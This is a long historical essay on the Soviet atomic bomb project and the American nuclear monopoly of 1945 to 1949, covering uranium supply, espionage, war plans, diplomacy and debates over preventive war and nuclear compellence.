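Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least four years and at most twenty to build a bomb. He thought the exact figure "not nearly as important" as whether the Soviets would be willing partners once they had the bomb, so his advice did not depend on it. He urged Truman to approach Moscow directly and soon, even if that meant a Soviet bomb a little earlier, because negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious and lead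 them to work harder to build their own.

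## 1943 to 1949: how the Soviet Union built its bomb, and how much time espionage saved

Groves had expected a shortage of uranium and weak heavy industry to delay the Soviet project, and he was right about both. Soviet agents delivered the design of the Nagasaki bomb in the summer of 1945, but the project did not have enough plutonium to build one until the summer of 1949. How much time the theft saved therefore depends on how far it shortened the project's critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish date. Saving a year on a task outside that sequence does not finish a project any sooner.

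### Kurchatov's laboratory

Soviet physicists had made considerable progress on their own before Germany invaded in June 1941. That year Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of fissile uranium. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly, according to David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Peierls had wondered whether he should publish the paper, which he and Otto Frisch also used for the memorandum that led to Britain's MAUD report.

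The invasion stopped this work. The MAUD report reached Moscow that autumn as the German army approached the city, and nobody acted on it. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also distrusted his British agents because their material seemed too good. According to a KGB officer's letter in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Beria suspected an enemy trick to make the Soviet Union waste huge resources on work with no future.

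Stalin ordered a small study in September 1942. Early the next year Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. Kurchatov had been protecting ships from magnetic mines and doubted that he should leave war work for a bomb that would probably not be ready before the war ended.

Igor Kurchatov first saw the stolen papers in October or November 1942, and concluded from the MAUD report that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In March 1943 he wrote a note by hand, in a single copy, to Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised the project day to day. He wrote that if plutonium behaved like uranium-235, the project could make it in a reactor and use it in a bomb. He also told Pervukhin that the intelligence allowed them "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

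In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 reports from the United States. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, lists the subjects of 187 of them: 61 were about reactors, 55 about the chemistry of uranium, 47 about separating isotopes by diffusion or centrifuge, 14 about plutonium and neptunium, and only 10 about a uranium bomb itself. Most of the listed reports therefore concerned the production of fissile material, which later took up most of the Soviet project's time.

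Kurchatov still had too few people to do much with the intelligence. At the end of April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, while the Manhattan Project was approaching its peak of about 125,000. In May 1945, weeks before the first American test, he and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people. Until Hiroshima, the intelligence influenced what Soviet physicists worked on but did little to increase their number.

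### The crash programme

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme. It set up a Special Committee under Beria, which could give orders to any ministry, and a new agency to build and run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense, although large parts of the country were in ruins and the war had killed 26 or 27 million people.

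According to official figures, the project had more than 600,000 workers in 1951. Roughly half worked on finding or mining uranium, with about 200,000 mining in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 others worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants. Many of the labourers were prisoners.

Boris Chirkov, the secret police colonel who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled in a memoir that Stalin expected the Americans to need about five years to arm their air force with atomic bombs. Kurchatov had assured the Politburo that he could build a Soviet bomb in that time if he had uranium. His official schedule was more ambitious, with the first bombs due in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date, and they kept moving it back. The test took place in August 1949, about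 two years behind Kurchatov's schedule, and shocked the Americans, who had not expected it so soon.

### The search for uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the uranium for a bomb. That December Groves claimed the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviet army. On Groves's orders, American aircraft had bombed the factory near Berlin where the Auer company made uranium metal for the German project.

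Kurchatov's first experimental reactor would take about 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor another 150. In May 1945, Laboratory No. 2 had only seven tons of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000).

That month about 40 Soviet atomic scientists began to arrive in Germany, many of them dressed as secret police colonels. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a trading company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. The company's manager would not tell them where it was, so they handed him to military counterintelligence, and by the next morning he had named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten in the Soviet zone. In the last of the ten, the two physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels in a tannery's warehouse. Another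 team found nearly 100 tons at the bombed Auer factory.

Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Uranium makes up about 85% of the oxide by weight, so the 300 tons would have yielded at most about 250 tons of metal, a little more than the two reactors needed for their first fuel loads. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year.

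New mines took longer to develop. In April 1945 the Central Asian mines had only 565 workers, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried ore down from the Pamir mountains. Then in 1946 Soviet prospectors found that the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, held very large deposits. Shamberg gives the output of both regions in tons of uranium:

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Eastern Europe's share |
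|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | No figure | 60 | No figure |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

The total by the end of 1950 was almost 4,000 tons, far more than the CIA's 1947 estimate of all Soviet stocks and reserves. Groves had bought up the ore that geologists knew about in 1945, when hardly anyone had had a reason to look for more. Holloway points out that governments found uranium in many kinds of rock once they wanted it badly. Still, for a year or two the ore shortage probably slowed the Soviet project more than any secret the Americans were still keeping.

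### From the first reactor to the test

The first reactor also needed hundreds of tons of very pure graphite. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment to make it, and began production in August 1945. Kurchatov started the reactor on December 25, 1946, with 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite. Beria came to watch, was disappointed that there was so little to see, and asked how he could be sure that the reactor was running.

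By then engineers had been designing the production reactor for nine months. In 1947 and 1948, about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the plutonium complex at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city in the Urals. The reactor reached full power on June 22, 1948, but it kept breaking down, and the engineers had to stop it for major repairs.

Sources disagree about how long this stoppage lasted. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the reactor was out of action for a year, while Shamberg dates the repairs from January to the end of March 1949. The shorter period is much more likely, because if the reactor had stopped for a year after June 1948, it could hardly have produced enough plutonium for a bomb by August 1949. Holloway may have been counting all the time since the reactor started during which it had problems.

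A chemical plant next to the reactor delivered its first plutonium in February 1949. Metallurgists made an 8.7-gram piece of the metal in April and finished the plutonium parts for a bomb by the beginning of August. The project tested the bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on August 29, within about four weeks of having the plutonium for it.

The Soviet project took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, one month longer than the Manhattan Project took between the same two steps. The Americans spent part of that time inventing implosion, while the Soviet designers had a description of the bomb before they had a reactor. But the Americans had far better industry and more uranium, and they used pilot plants and several large reactors. The similar totals fit the view that the Soviet project was held up mostly by the time needed to get its plants running, though they do not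 prove that having the design saved no time.

### What the German specialists contributed

About 200 German specialists went to work for the Soviet atomic project. By the end of 1948, the project had about 300 German specialists and skilled workers. Some went willingly, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, who doubted he could compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Others had little choice. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms found Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer company's chief scientist, in a village west of Berlin and asked him to come into the city for a few days of discussions. Riehl later wrote that "the few days lasted for 10 years".

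Riehl's work mattered most for the 1949 test. He and 13 German colleagues used machinery from his old company to turn the captured oxide into metal for the reactors at a former munitions factory in Elektrostal, near Moscow. They improved the process with a purification method they read about in the *Smyth Report*. Soviet writers say the factory took six months of 1946 to work out how to make the metal, compared with 23 months in the United States. Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

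Most of the others worked on enriching uranium, at two institutes on the Black Sea, and their results came too late for the first bomb. A German-designed heavy water plant opened in 1952 and never ran properly. Max Steenbeck, who developed an important type of centrifuge at one of the institutes, called the idea that Germans had designed the Soviet bomb "nonsense". Beria did ask one of them, Manfred von Ardenne, to build the bomb, but von Ardenne thought he would never see Germany again if he did, and persuaded Beria to let him work on enrichment instead.

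German equipment was useful too. Soviet laboratories were so poor during the war that physicists borrowed simple meters from one another for a day or two at a time. A scientist who built instruments for the 1949 test recalled that his group had assembled them mainly from German parts.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved the Soviet project up to five years, which seems too high for the captured uranium alone. By the end of 1947 the new mines had produced about 335 tons of uranium, and the two reactors needed 196 tons for their first loads. Without the captured uranium, and even after losses in processing, the project could probably have started the first reactor some months later, in 1947, and the production reactor not long after June 1948. Kurchatov's figure of one year is more plausible for the captured uranium. Five years would make more sense as an estimate of the time saved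 by everything the Soviet Union took from Germany, including Riehl's metal, the instruments and the Erzgebirge mines. Without any of these, Kurchatov would have had to depend on uranium from Central Asia, which did not produce 200 tons in total until 1948.

### What Kurchatov and Beria did with the papers

The stolen papers corrected several of the Soviet physicists' mistakes. In 1943 they showed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs's reports explained why plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium of their own to measure, and Holloway says this information was completely new to them.

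The papers also led Kurchatov to change the method of enrichment. Soviet physicists had preferred centrifuges before the war, but Kurchatov saw from the papers that the Americans relied on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The Soviet diffusion plant started up in 1948 and produced nothing useful at first. The gas corroded the equipment, and engineers had to replace almost 5,000 leaking compressors. Even after the repairs, the uranium had to go through another kind of machine before it was enriched enough for a bomb. The project had 29 American reports on diffusion by mid-1943 and later received much more from Fuchs and others, but it had no highly enriched uranium before 1951. The documents did not give engineers the skill of making thousands of machines run together.

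Copying the Americans may even have slowed the Soviet Union down here. Steenbeck's group later made the centrifuge work, and Soviet engineers eventually considered it a much better method. However, the only Soviet centrifuge of the early 1940s weighed almost a ton and had no clear future, so Kurchatov had good reason to choose the method the Americans were using.

Beria valued the intelligence partly because he did not trust his scientists. He knew no physics, but the intelligence let him compare their proposals with what had worked in America. When a physicist at the plutonium plant showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. After the 1949 test, he drove to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

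This distrust favoured an exact copy. Peter Kapitsa, one of two physicists on the Special Committee, wanted an original Soviet approach, and he complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa left the committee in December 1945. Khariton, who headed the new weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They started from a report based on Fuchs's information, according to the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). Soviet designers also worked on a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, but did not test it until 1951.

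Very few of the scientists knew about the stolen papers. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let his colleagues repeat the experiments and calculations. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and many admired his intuition. Repeating the work took time, but it protected the project against errors and disinformation, and it trained people who would have to build the bomb. Confirming a correct answer was still quicker than searching for one among several wrong ones.

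### Spies or scientists

This secrecy within the project caused a bitter argument when the archives began to open. In 1992 the KGB's successors gave about 300 pages of documents to a Moscow institute for the history of science, which prepared most of them for publication in its journal. The Russian atomic ministry had the issue withdrawn because two of the documents, including Fuchs's description of the American bomb, might have helped other countries make nuclear weapons. Copies got out anyway, and retired intelligence officers began giving interviews and publishing memoirs. Some accounts gave the spies the main credit for the Soviet bomb.

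*Soviet scientists speak out*, a 1993 article, reports a lecture in which Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected the idea that Soviet scientists deserved little credit for the bomb, and pointed to what Soviet physicists had done before 1941. In *The Khariton version*, the two men suggested that some intelligence veterans had exaggerated their own importance. A journalist at the newspaper *Izvestia* published new material from one of those veterans, Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky, in *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, but declined to take sides.

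The scientists and the intelligence officers both had reputations to defend, and both were partly right. Khariton knew better than almost anyone that the first bomb was a copy, but most of his colleagues had honestly believed that the work was theirs, and it was in the sense that they had done it all again. The intelligence officers could show what they had delivered, but they could not have known how much time it saved because they did not run the laboratories or the plants.

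### One year, two years or three

Historians usually say that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years. Richard Rhodes, the American historian of the bomb, puts it at about two. A simple argument for that figure is that the Soviet designers' own bomb dates from 1951, so without an American design to copy, their first test would have come that year instead of in 1949.

The 1951 test of the Soviets' own design doesn't show clearly how much time espionage saved. Khariton's laboratory gave priority to the copy of the American bomb, which may have delayed its own design, but the designers also learned a great deal from building and testing the copy, which may have sped it up. Comparing the 1951 test with the 1949 one also leaves out any time saved by the reactor papers of 1943.

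Holloway's estimate is somewhat longer. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved between about sixteen months and a little over three years. He adds that Soviet physicists could use the information only because they were already so advanced. A country without physicists like Kurchatov and Khariton would have gained much less from the same papers.

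Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to estimate how much time espionage saved, because the Soviet scientists redid the American work. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but the critical path still shows where espionage could have saved time.

| Leak | Reached Moscow | What held up its use | Likely saving on the 1949 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-uranium reactors and plutonium | By March 1943 | Very little uranium until late 1945 | A few months to a year |
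| Gaseous diffusion | From 1943 | No highly enriched uranium until 1951 | None |
| Implosion and the bomb's design | February to October 1945 | No plutonium for a bomb until August 1949 | None to about two years |

The reactor papers probably did shorten the Soviet project. They gave Kurchatov a reason to order pure graphite and uranium metal during the war, so the graphite was ready when the crash programme began. But the *Smyth Report* revealed the same route to everyone in August 1945. Without spies, Soviet physicists could have learned of it then at the latest, and the first reactor would still have had to wait for German uranium, most of which became metal only in the second half of 1946. If the Americans had published nothing either, the Soviet Union might have lost much more time. Any estimate of the time espionage saved therefore depends on whether one assumes the United States would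 still have published what it did.

How much time the stolen design saved depends on when Khariton's group would have discovered implosion for itself, since the *Smyth Report* had left it out. Soviet designers would probably have planned a plutonium gun, as Los Alamos did, and learned that it would not work after measuring plutonium from their first reactor, perhaps in early 1948. Los Alamos needed a year to go from that discovery to a test. If Khariton's group had been as fast, it would have had a design by early 1949, still months before the plutonium was ready, and the stolen design would have saved no time. If it had needed three years, the first test would have come in early 1951. The longer time is plausible because Los Alamos had an extraordinary group of scientists and had already done some work on implosion before it gave up the gun.

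These savings do not simply add up, because designers and plant builders worked at the same time. A project can test a bomb only when it has both the plutonium and a design, so the date of the test is the later of the two:

*test date = max(plutonium ready, design ready)*

Suppose that without the spies the plutonium had come six months late, in February 1950, and the design had been ready in January 1951. The test would then have slipped by 17 months, entirely because of the design. If the design had been ready by January 1950 instead, the test would have slipped by only six months, while it waited for the plutonium.

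An estimate of one to two years saved is thus reasonable, but it rests largely on a guess about how quickly a few dozen Soviet scientists would have invented implosion. The evidence is compatible with anything from a few months to about three years. Such dates are hard to forecast even with inside knowledge. Kurchatov knew his staff and plants and had read the stolen papers, but he still expected the first bomb two years earlier than it was ready.

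## 1945 to 1949: what the monopoly gained for the United States

The American monopoly lasted a little over four years, and the United States had hardly any bombs for the first two. The stockpile figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the war plans from Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000).

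| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Combined power (million tons of TNT) | War plan or study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | First report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | Pincher |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | Broiler |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | Crankshaft |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | Harmon Report |

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from an American environmental group, lists higher figures, with 32 bombs in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. But each of these is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, so the group was probably converting midyear counts into end-of-year ones. If so, the United States had roughly 190 bombs on the day of the Soviet test, more than nine-tenths of them built in the previous two years.

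### Bombs, aircraft and crews

The Air Force could have dropped even fewer bombs than these numbers suggest, because the bombs were stored as parts. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission probably had parts for seven bombs and had assembled none of them. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and for a time technical trouble seemed likely to close at least part of the Hanford plutonium plant. When Truman learned all this in 1947, someone present thought he "looked grim and gray".

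The atomic bomb was too large and heavy for ordinary B-29 bombers, so the Manhattan Project had ordered a special version, described in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Project Silverplate* (2014). The historian David Rosenberg found that in 1948 the Air Force still had only about 30 of these aircraft, all in one bomb group in New Mexico, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. By June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, more than 260 aircraft could deliver atomic bombs to Soviet targets.

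Very few people knew the size of the stockpile. Senator McMahon asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying only the atomic energy commissioners, some senior officers and a few others could answer. Hiding the size of the stockpile may have helped American diplomacy more than hiding the bomb's design, which Moscow already had. A government that knew there were 13 unassembled bombs would have feared them less than one that had to guess the number.

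### What the planners expected the bomb to do

American planners thought of atomic bombing as a more powerful version of what their air force had done to Germany and Japan. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs approved a report that proposed using the bomb against industrial areas and population centres. Pincher, a war plan drafted between April and June 1946, called for bombers to attack at once from Britain, Egypt and India while the Navy blockaded Soviet ports and the United States mobilised for an invasion. Broiler and Crankshaft began the same way. Crankshaft also considered attacking the Soviet population directly to break its will, but the planners decided against it because they did not understand how killing civilians would lead to surrender.

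In 1948 the Joint Chiefs asked a committee to judge whether an atomic offensive against the Soviet Union would work. The Harmon Report of May 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country. The attacks might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight". The committee still supported the offensive because it believed nothing else could do serious damage quickly.

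By one estimate, defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The official stockpile passed that number only between 1950 and 1951, after the monopoly had ended.

Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes Offtackle, the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. The planners assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe regardless of American bombing. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. From fragmentary evidence, Holloway thinks Soviet planners in 1950 expected much the same war. Neither side's military planners thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

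### London, Iran, the Baruch Plan and Berlin

The bomb's first effect on Soviet policy was to hasten the Soviet attack on Japanese forces. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin had planned to attack on August 10, 1945, but after Hiroshima moved the date forward by 48 hours. He feared that Japan would surrender before he could claim the territory and the rights in Manchuria that Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him for joining the war.

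James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, thought the bomb would help him put political pressure on Moscow. He had his first chance in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to discuss peace treaties. Byrnes wanted the Soviet Union to accept broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. He made no threat, though an aide recorded him joking with Molotov about pulling an atomic bomb out of his pocket.

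Molotov conceded nothing, and the meeting broke up without agreement. In December Byrnes went to Moscow to seek a compromise and settled for minor changes in the two governments. That month Stalin, who had been accusing Molotov of being too soft on the West, wrote to Molotov and other colleagues about the need for "tenacity and steadfastness". He reasoned that if the Americans found they could intimidate him once, they would keep doing it.

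Stalin did retreat in Iran. Soviet troops had occupied the north during the war and were due to leave by March 2, 1946. They stayed, and Washington backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations. Later that month Moscow announced that the troops would leave, and they were gone by May. Truman said in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but his staff said the same day that he had not meant the word literally, and historians have never found one. Iran had also promised Stalin a share in its northern oil, though its parliament rejected the deal in 1947. The United States had nine bombs in its stockpile and is not known to have threatened to use them, so the promise of oil and the publicity explain the withdrawal at least as well as the atomic monopoly does.

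Through the Baruch Plan, the United States tried to exchange its monopoly for a more lasting system of international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. An international authority would own or control the world's dangerous atomic activities, from mining onwards, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working. Soviet diplomats answered that all states should ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before discussing inspection.

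The two sides could not agree on who would take the first risk. Under Baruch's order of steps, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs with no means of checking for a secret Soviet project, which did in fact exist. Even if Baruch's plan had been fully carried out, the Americans would have kept their experience of building a bomb, and the Soviet Union would have stopped before gaining it. Hatz cites research concluding that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and other work that blames the lack of agreement on excessive secrecy and American domestic politics as well as the growing hostility between the two governments.

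Baruch did not threaten anyone with the bomb, but on July 1, 1946, less than three weeks after his speech, the United States exploded one over a fleet of old warships in the Pacific while Soviet observers watched. Stalin told a British journalist that year that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with "weak nerves".

Better terms probably would not have persuaded Stalin. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr's idea that an early, open approach to Moscow could have led to cooperation, but he now believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin about the American bomb before using it. Between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for relations between them.

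The United States came closest to using the bomb as a diplomatic tool during the Berlin crisis. American, British and French troops occupied the western half of the city, which lay inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals leading to it. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state or, failing that, to push them out of Berlin. The United States wanted to stay in the city without a war, so it supplied the population by air.

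In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe. They were the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, as newspapers were sure to notice, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Truman made no explicit threat. In September he endorsed a policy paper that said the United States had to be ready to use atomic weapons but did not specify when it would.

The bombers did not make Stalin lift the blockade of Berlin, which he kept up for another ten months, until the airlift had got the city through a winter. They may have helped to protect the airlift, since Soviet fighters could have shot down the transport aircraft and Stalin never ordered them to. But he had other reasons not to start a war, and nobody knows whether he realised that the B-29s had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

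These episodes fit Holloway's view that the bomb made Stalin more careful about war and less willing to give way in negotiations. Stalin feared American pressure. He avoided steps that would lead to war with a country that had atomic bombs, but he also refused concessions he might otherwise have considered, because he did not want to look like someone whom bombs could frighten. He felt able to be stubborn because he saw that the United States was demobilising and did not expect it to attack. According to Holloway, he thought the next world war was 20 or 30 years away.

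Holloway sees the Berlin blockade as partly a demonstration that the Soviet Union would not be intimidated. But it backfired on Stalin by helping to bring about the North Atlantic Treaty, which committed the United States to defend Western Europe, an outcome he badly wanted to avoid.

### The argument for using the lead before it was gone

Some Americans concluded from the monopoly that if war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway, it was better to have it early. The United States could attack without fear of atomic retaliation only until the Soviet Union had its own bombs. After that, Soviet bombers might strike American cities without warning, and no defence could stop all of them.

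Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the board that evaluated the 1946 tests in the Pacific, recommended preventive war in a secret memo, although his service, the Navy, had less to gain from atomic bombing than the Air Force.

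The board as a whole, chaired by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came close to the same position. In December 1947 it advised the country to change what it counted as aggression and to be prepared to attack before an enemy could do serious harm. The Joint Chiefs marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention and left the decision to him. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, suggested a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack, although retaliation normally means responding to an attack that has already happened.

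Gentile treats all this as support for preventive war, and he is right that the military was planning to win a war more than to deter one. But he uses the term both for striking an enemy that is about to attack and for striking one that might become dangerous years later. Much of what the board wrote was about the first, but only the second has much to do with the monopoly, since the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to attack with until August 1949.

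The best-known public appeals for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

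The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this way of thinking in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954. He found that people in and around the government took preventive war more seriously than most historians had supposed, and that worry about the shifting nuclear balance affected policy for years after the Soviet test. By his account, the wasting asset was a large superiority in numbers, which outlasted the monopoly.

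The strength of the argument depends on three guesses. Let *N* be the cost of a war now, *L* the cost of a later war in which both sides have the bomb, *p* the chance that the later war happens if nobody strikes first, and *s* the chance that striking now prevents it. Attacking makes sense, on these terms alone, only if

*N < s × p × L*

Suppose a later war has a 30% chance of happening and would do five times as much harm as an earlier, preventive war. A strike that is certain to prevent the later war would avoid 1.5 times as much expected harm as it causes. If the strike has only an even chance of success, that figure falls to 0.75, and waiting is better. Advocates of preventive war tended to treat the later war as almost certain and to say little about whether a strike would succeed. A plan to sabotage a rival's AI project would depend on the same guesses.

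The military's own studies suggested that *s* was low. In 1948 the Air Force could not have destroyed the Soviet bomb project, because American intelligence could not locate most of its sites. The Harmon committee did not expect even a successful offensive against 70 Soviet cities to bring surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army would have occupied the countries the United States most wanted to protect. American troops would have had to invade and occupy the Soviet Union to end the project permanently.

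Truman rejected preventive war on principle. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and that the nation did not believe in aggression. Gentile agrees that the American ideal of never striking the first blow kept preventive war from becoming official policy. Forecasts of a long monopoly probably also helped by making the decision seem less urgent. According to a 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists, some of the spies may have passed on secrets partly because they feared an American attack while the monopoly lasted, but the West turned out to have no inclination to attack.

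### What statistics can say about a single monopoly

Political scientists have tried to measure whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. They distinguish deterrence (stopping a rival from doing something) from compellence (making a rival change what it is already doing), which is generally harder.

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and again in a 2017 book chapter, *Standoffs*. Each was a demand backed by a threat of force, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and states without them 32%. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% for all the others.

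The two researchers found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage even after they allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. They offer three reasons, all of which applied to Romania in 1945: nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, using them would provoke an enormous backlash, and a state making demands rarely has enough at stake to accept that backlash.

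Kroenig reached nearly the opposite result. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that the superior side was more than ten times as likely as the inferior side to achieve its basic goals. He argues that the superior side can run greater risks because it has less to lose in a nuclear war.

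The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Kroenig counted victories in crises, whether or not anyone made a compellent threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in the database he used contain no such threat. For example, the database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the database was well tested and that his result also held in a sample of all states.

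Success rates also don't measure how much a state gains. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain 45% on average and the weak ones 15%. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this objection by showing that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51% against 72%), but that comparison doesn't show how much they demanded.

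These figures are weak evidence about the American monopoly. Kroenig included only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which excludes the monopoly period. Sechser and Fuhrmann list every compellent threat that a nuclear state made outside an existing war, but their earliest American case is from 1961, so they have none from 1945 to 1949. Their 16% comes from episodes such as South Africa's threats against Botswana and Zambia, or the American demand that Panama remove Manuel Noriega. None of those targets had an army comparable to the Soviet Union's.

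The United States did not use the bomb to threaten the Soviet Union, either because Truman did not believe threats would work or because he did not want to make them. A monopoly cannot compel anyone if its owner never makes a demand. It is also possible that Stalin conceded something in advance, so that Washington never had to ask. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, doubt that this happens often, because a concession large enough to matter would be visible and a state has good reason to wait for a threat before yielding.

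*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* identifies only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded. The only one from the years of monopoly was Truman's warning to Japan, after Hiroshima, that more atomic bombs would follow. The paper excludes Berlin in 1948 as a case of deterrence. The version published in the journal *Security Studies* helps to explain the contrast between Japan and the Soviet Union by noting that Japan's leaders had gone to war without knowing that such a weapon would exist, whereas Stalin knew about the bomb at every step after the war and chose his disputes accordingly.

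Other researchers have asked why a state without the bomb would challenge one that has it. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, a study by Fanlo and Sukin, having more nuclear weapons is associated with victory in a crisis only when the two arsenals are similar in size. A state with a far inferior arsenal usually gives way before a crisis starts, and if it doesn't, the issue probably matters too much to it for threats to work. This fits Stalin's behaviour over Eastern Europe reasonably well, though he had the largest army in Europe and so had less reason than most to feel inferior.

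One of the four case studies in Avey's *Tempting Fate* is the tension between the Soviet Union and the United States from 1946 to 1948. Avey argues that a weak country can sometimes fight a nuclear state fairly safely, since its opponent would gain little and lose much by using the bomb. A country with a powerful army has more to fear, because the bomb might be its opponent's only way to avoid defeat. By this logic, the Soviet Union could confront the United States but had to stay well short of war, which is roughly what Stalin did in Berlin. The theory explains both the confrontation and the caution, though one case cannot prove it.

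### What the bomb did for Western Europe

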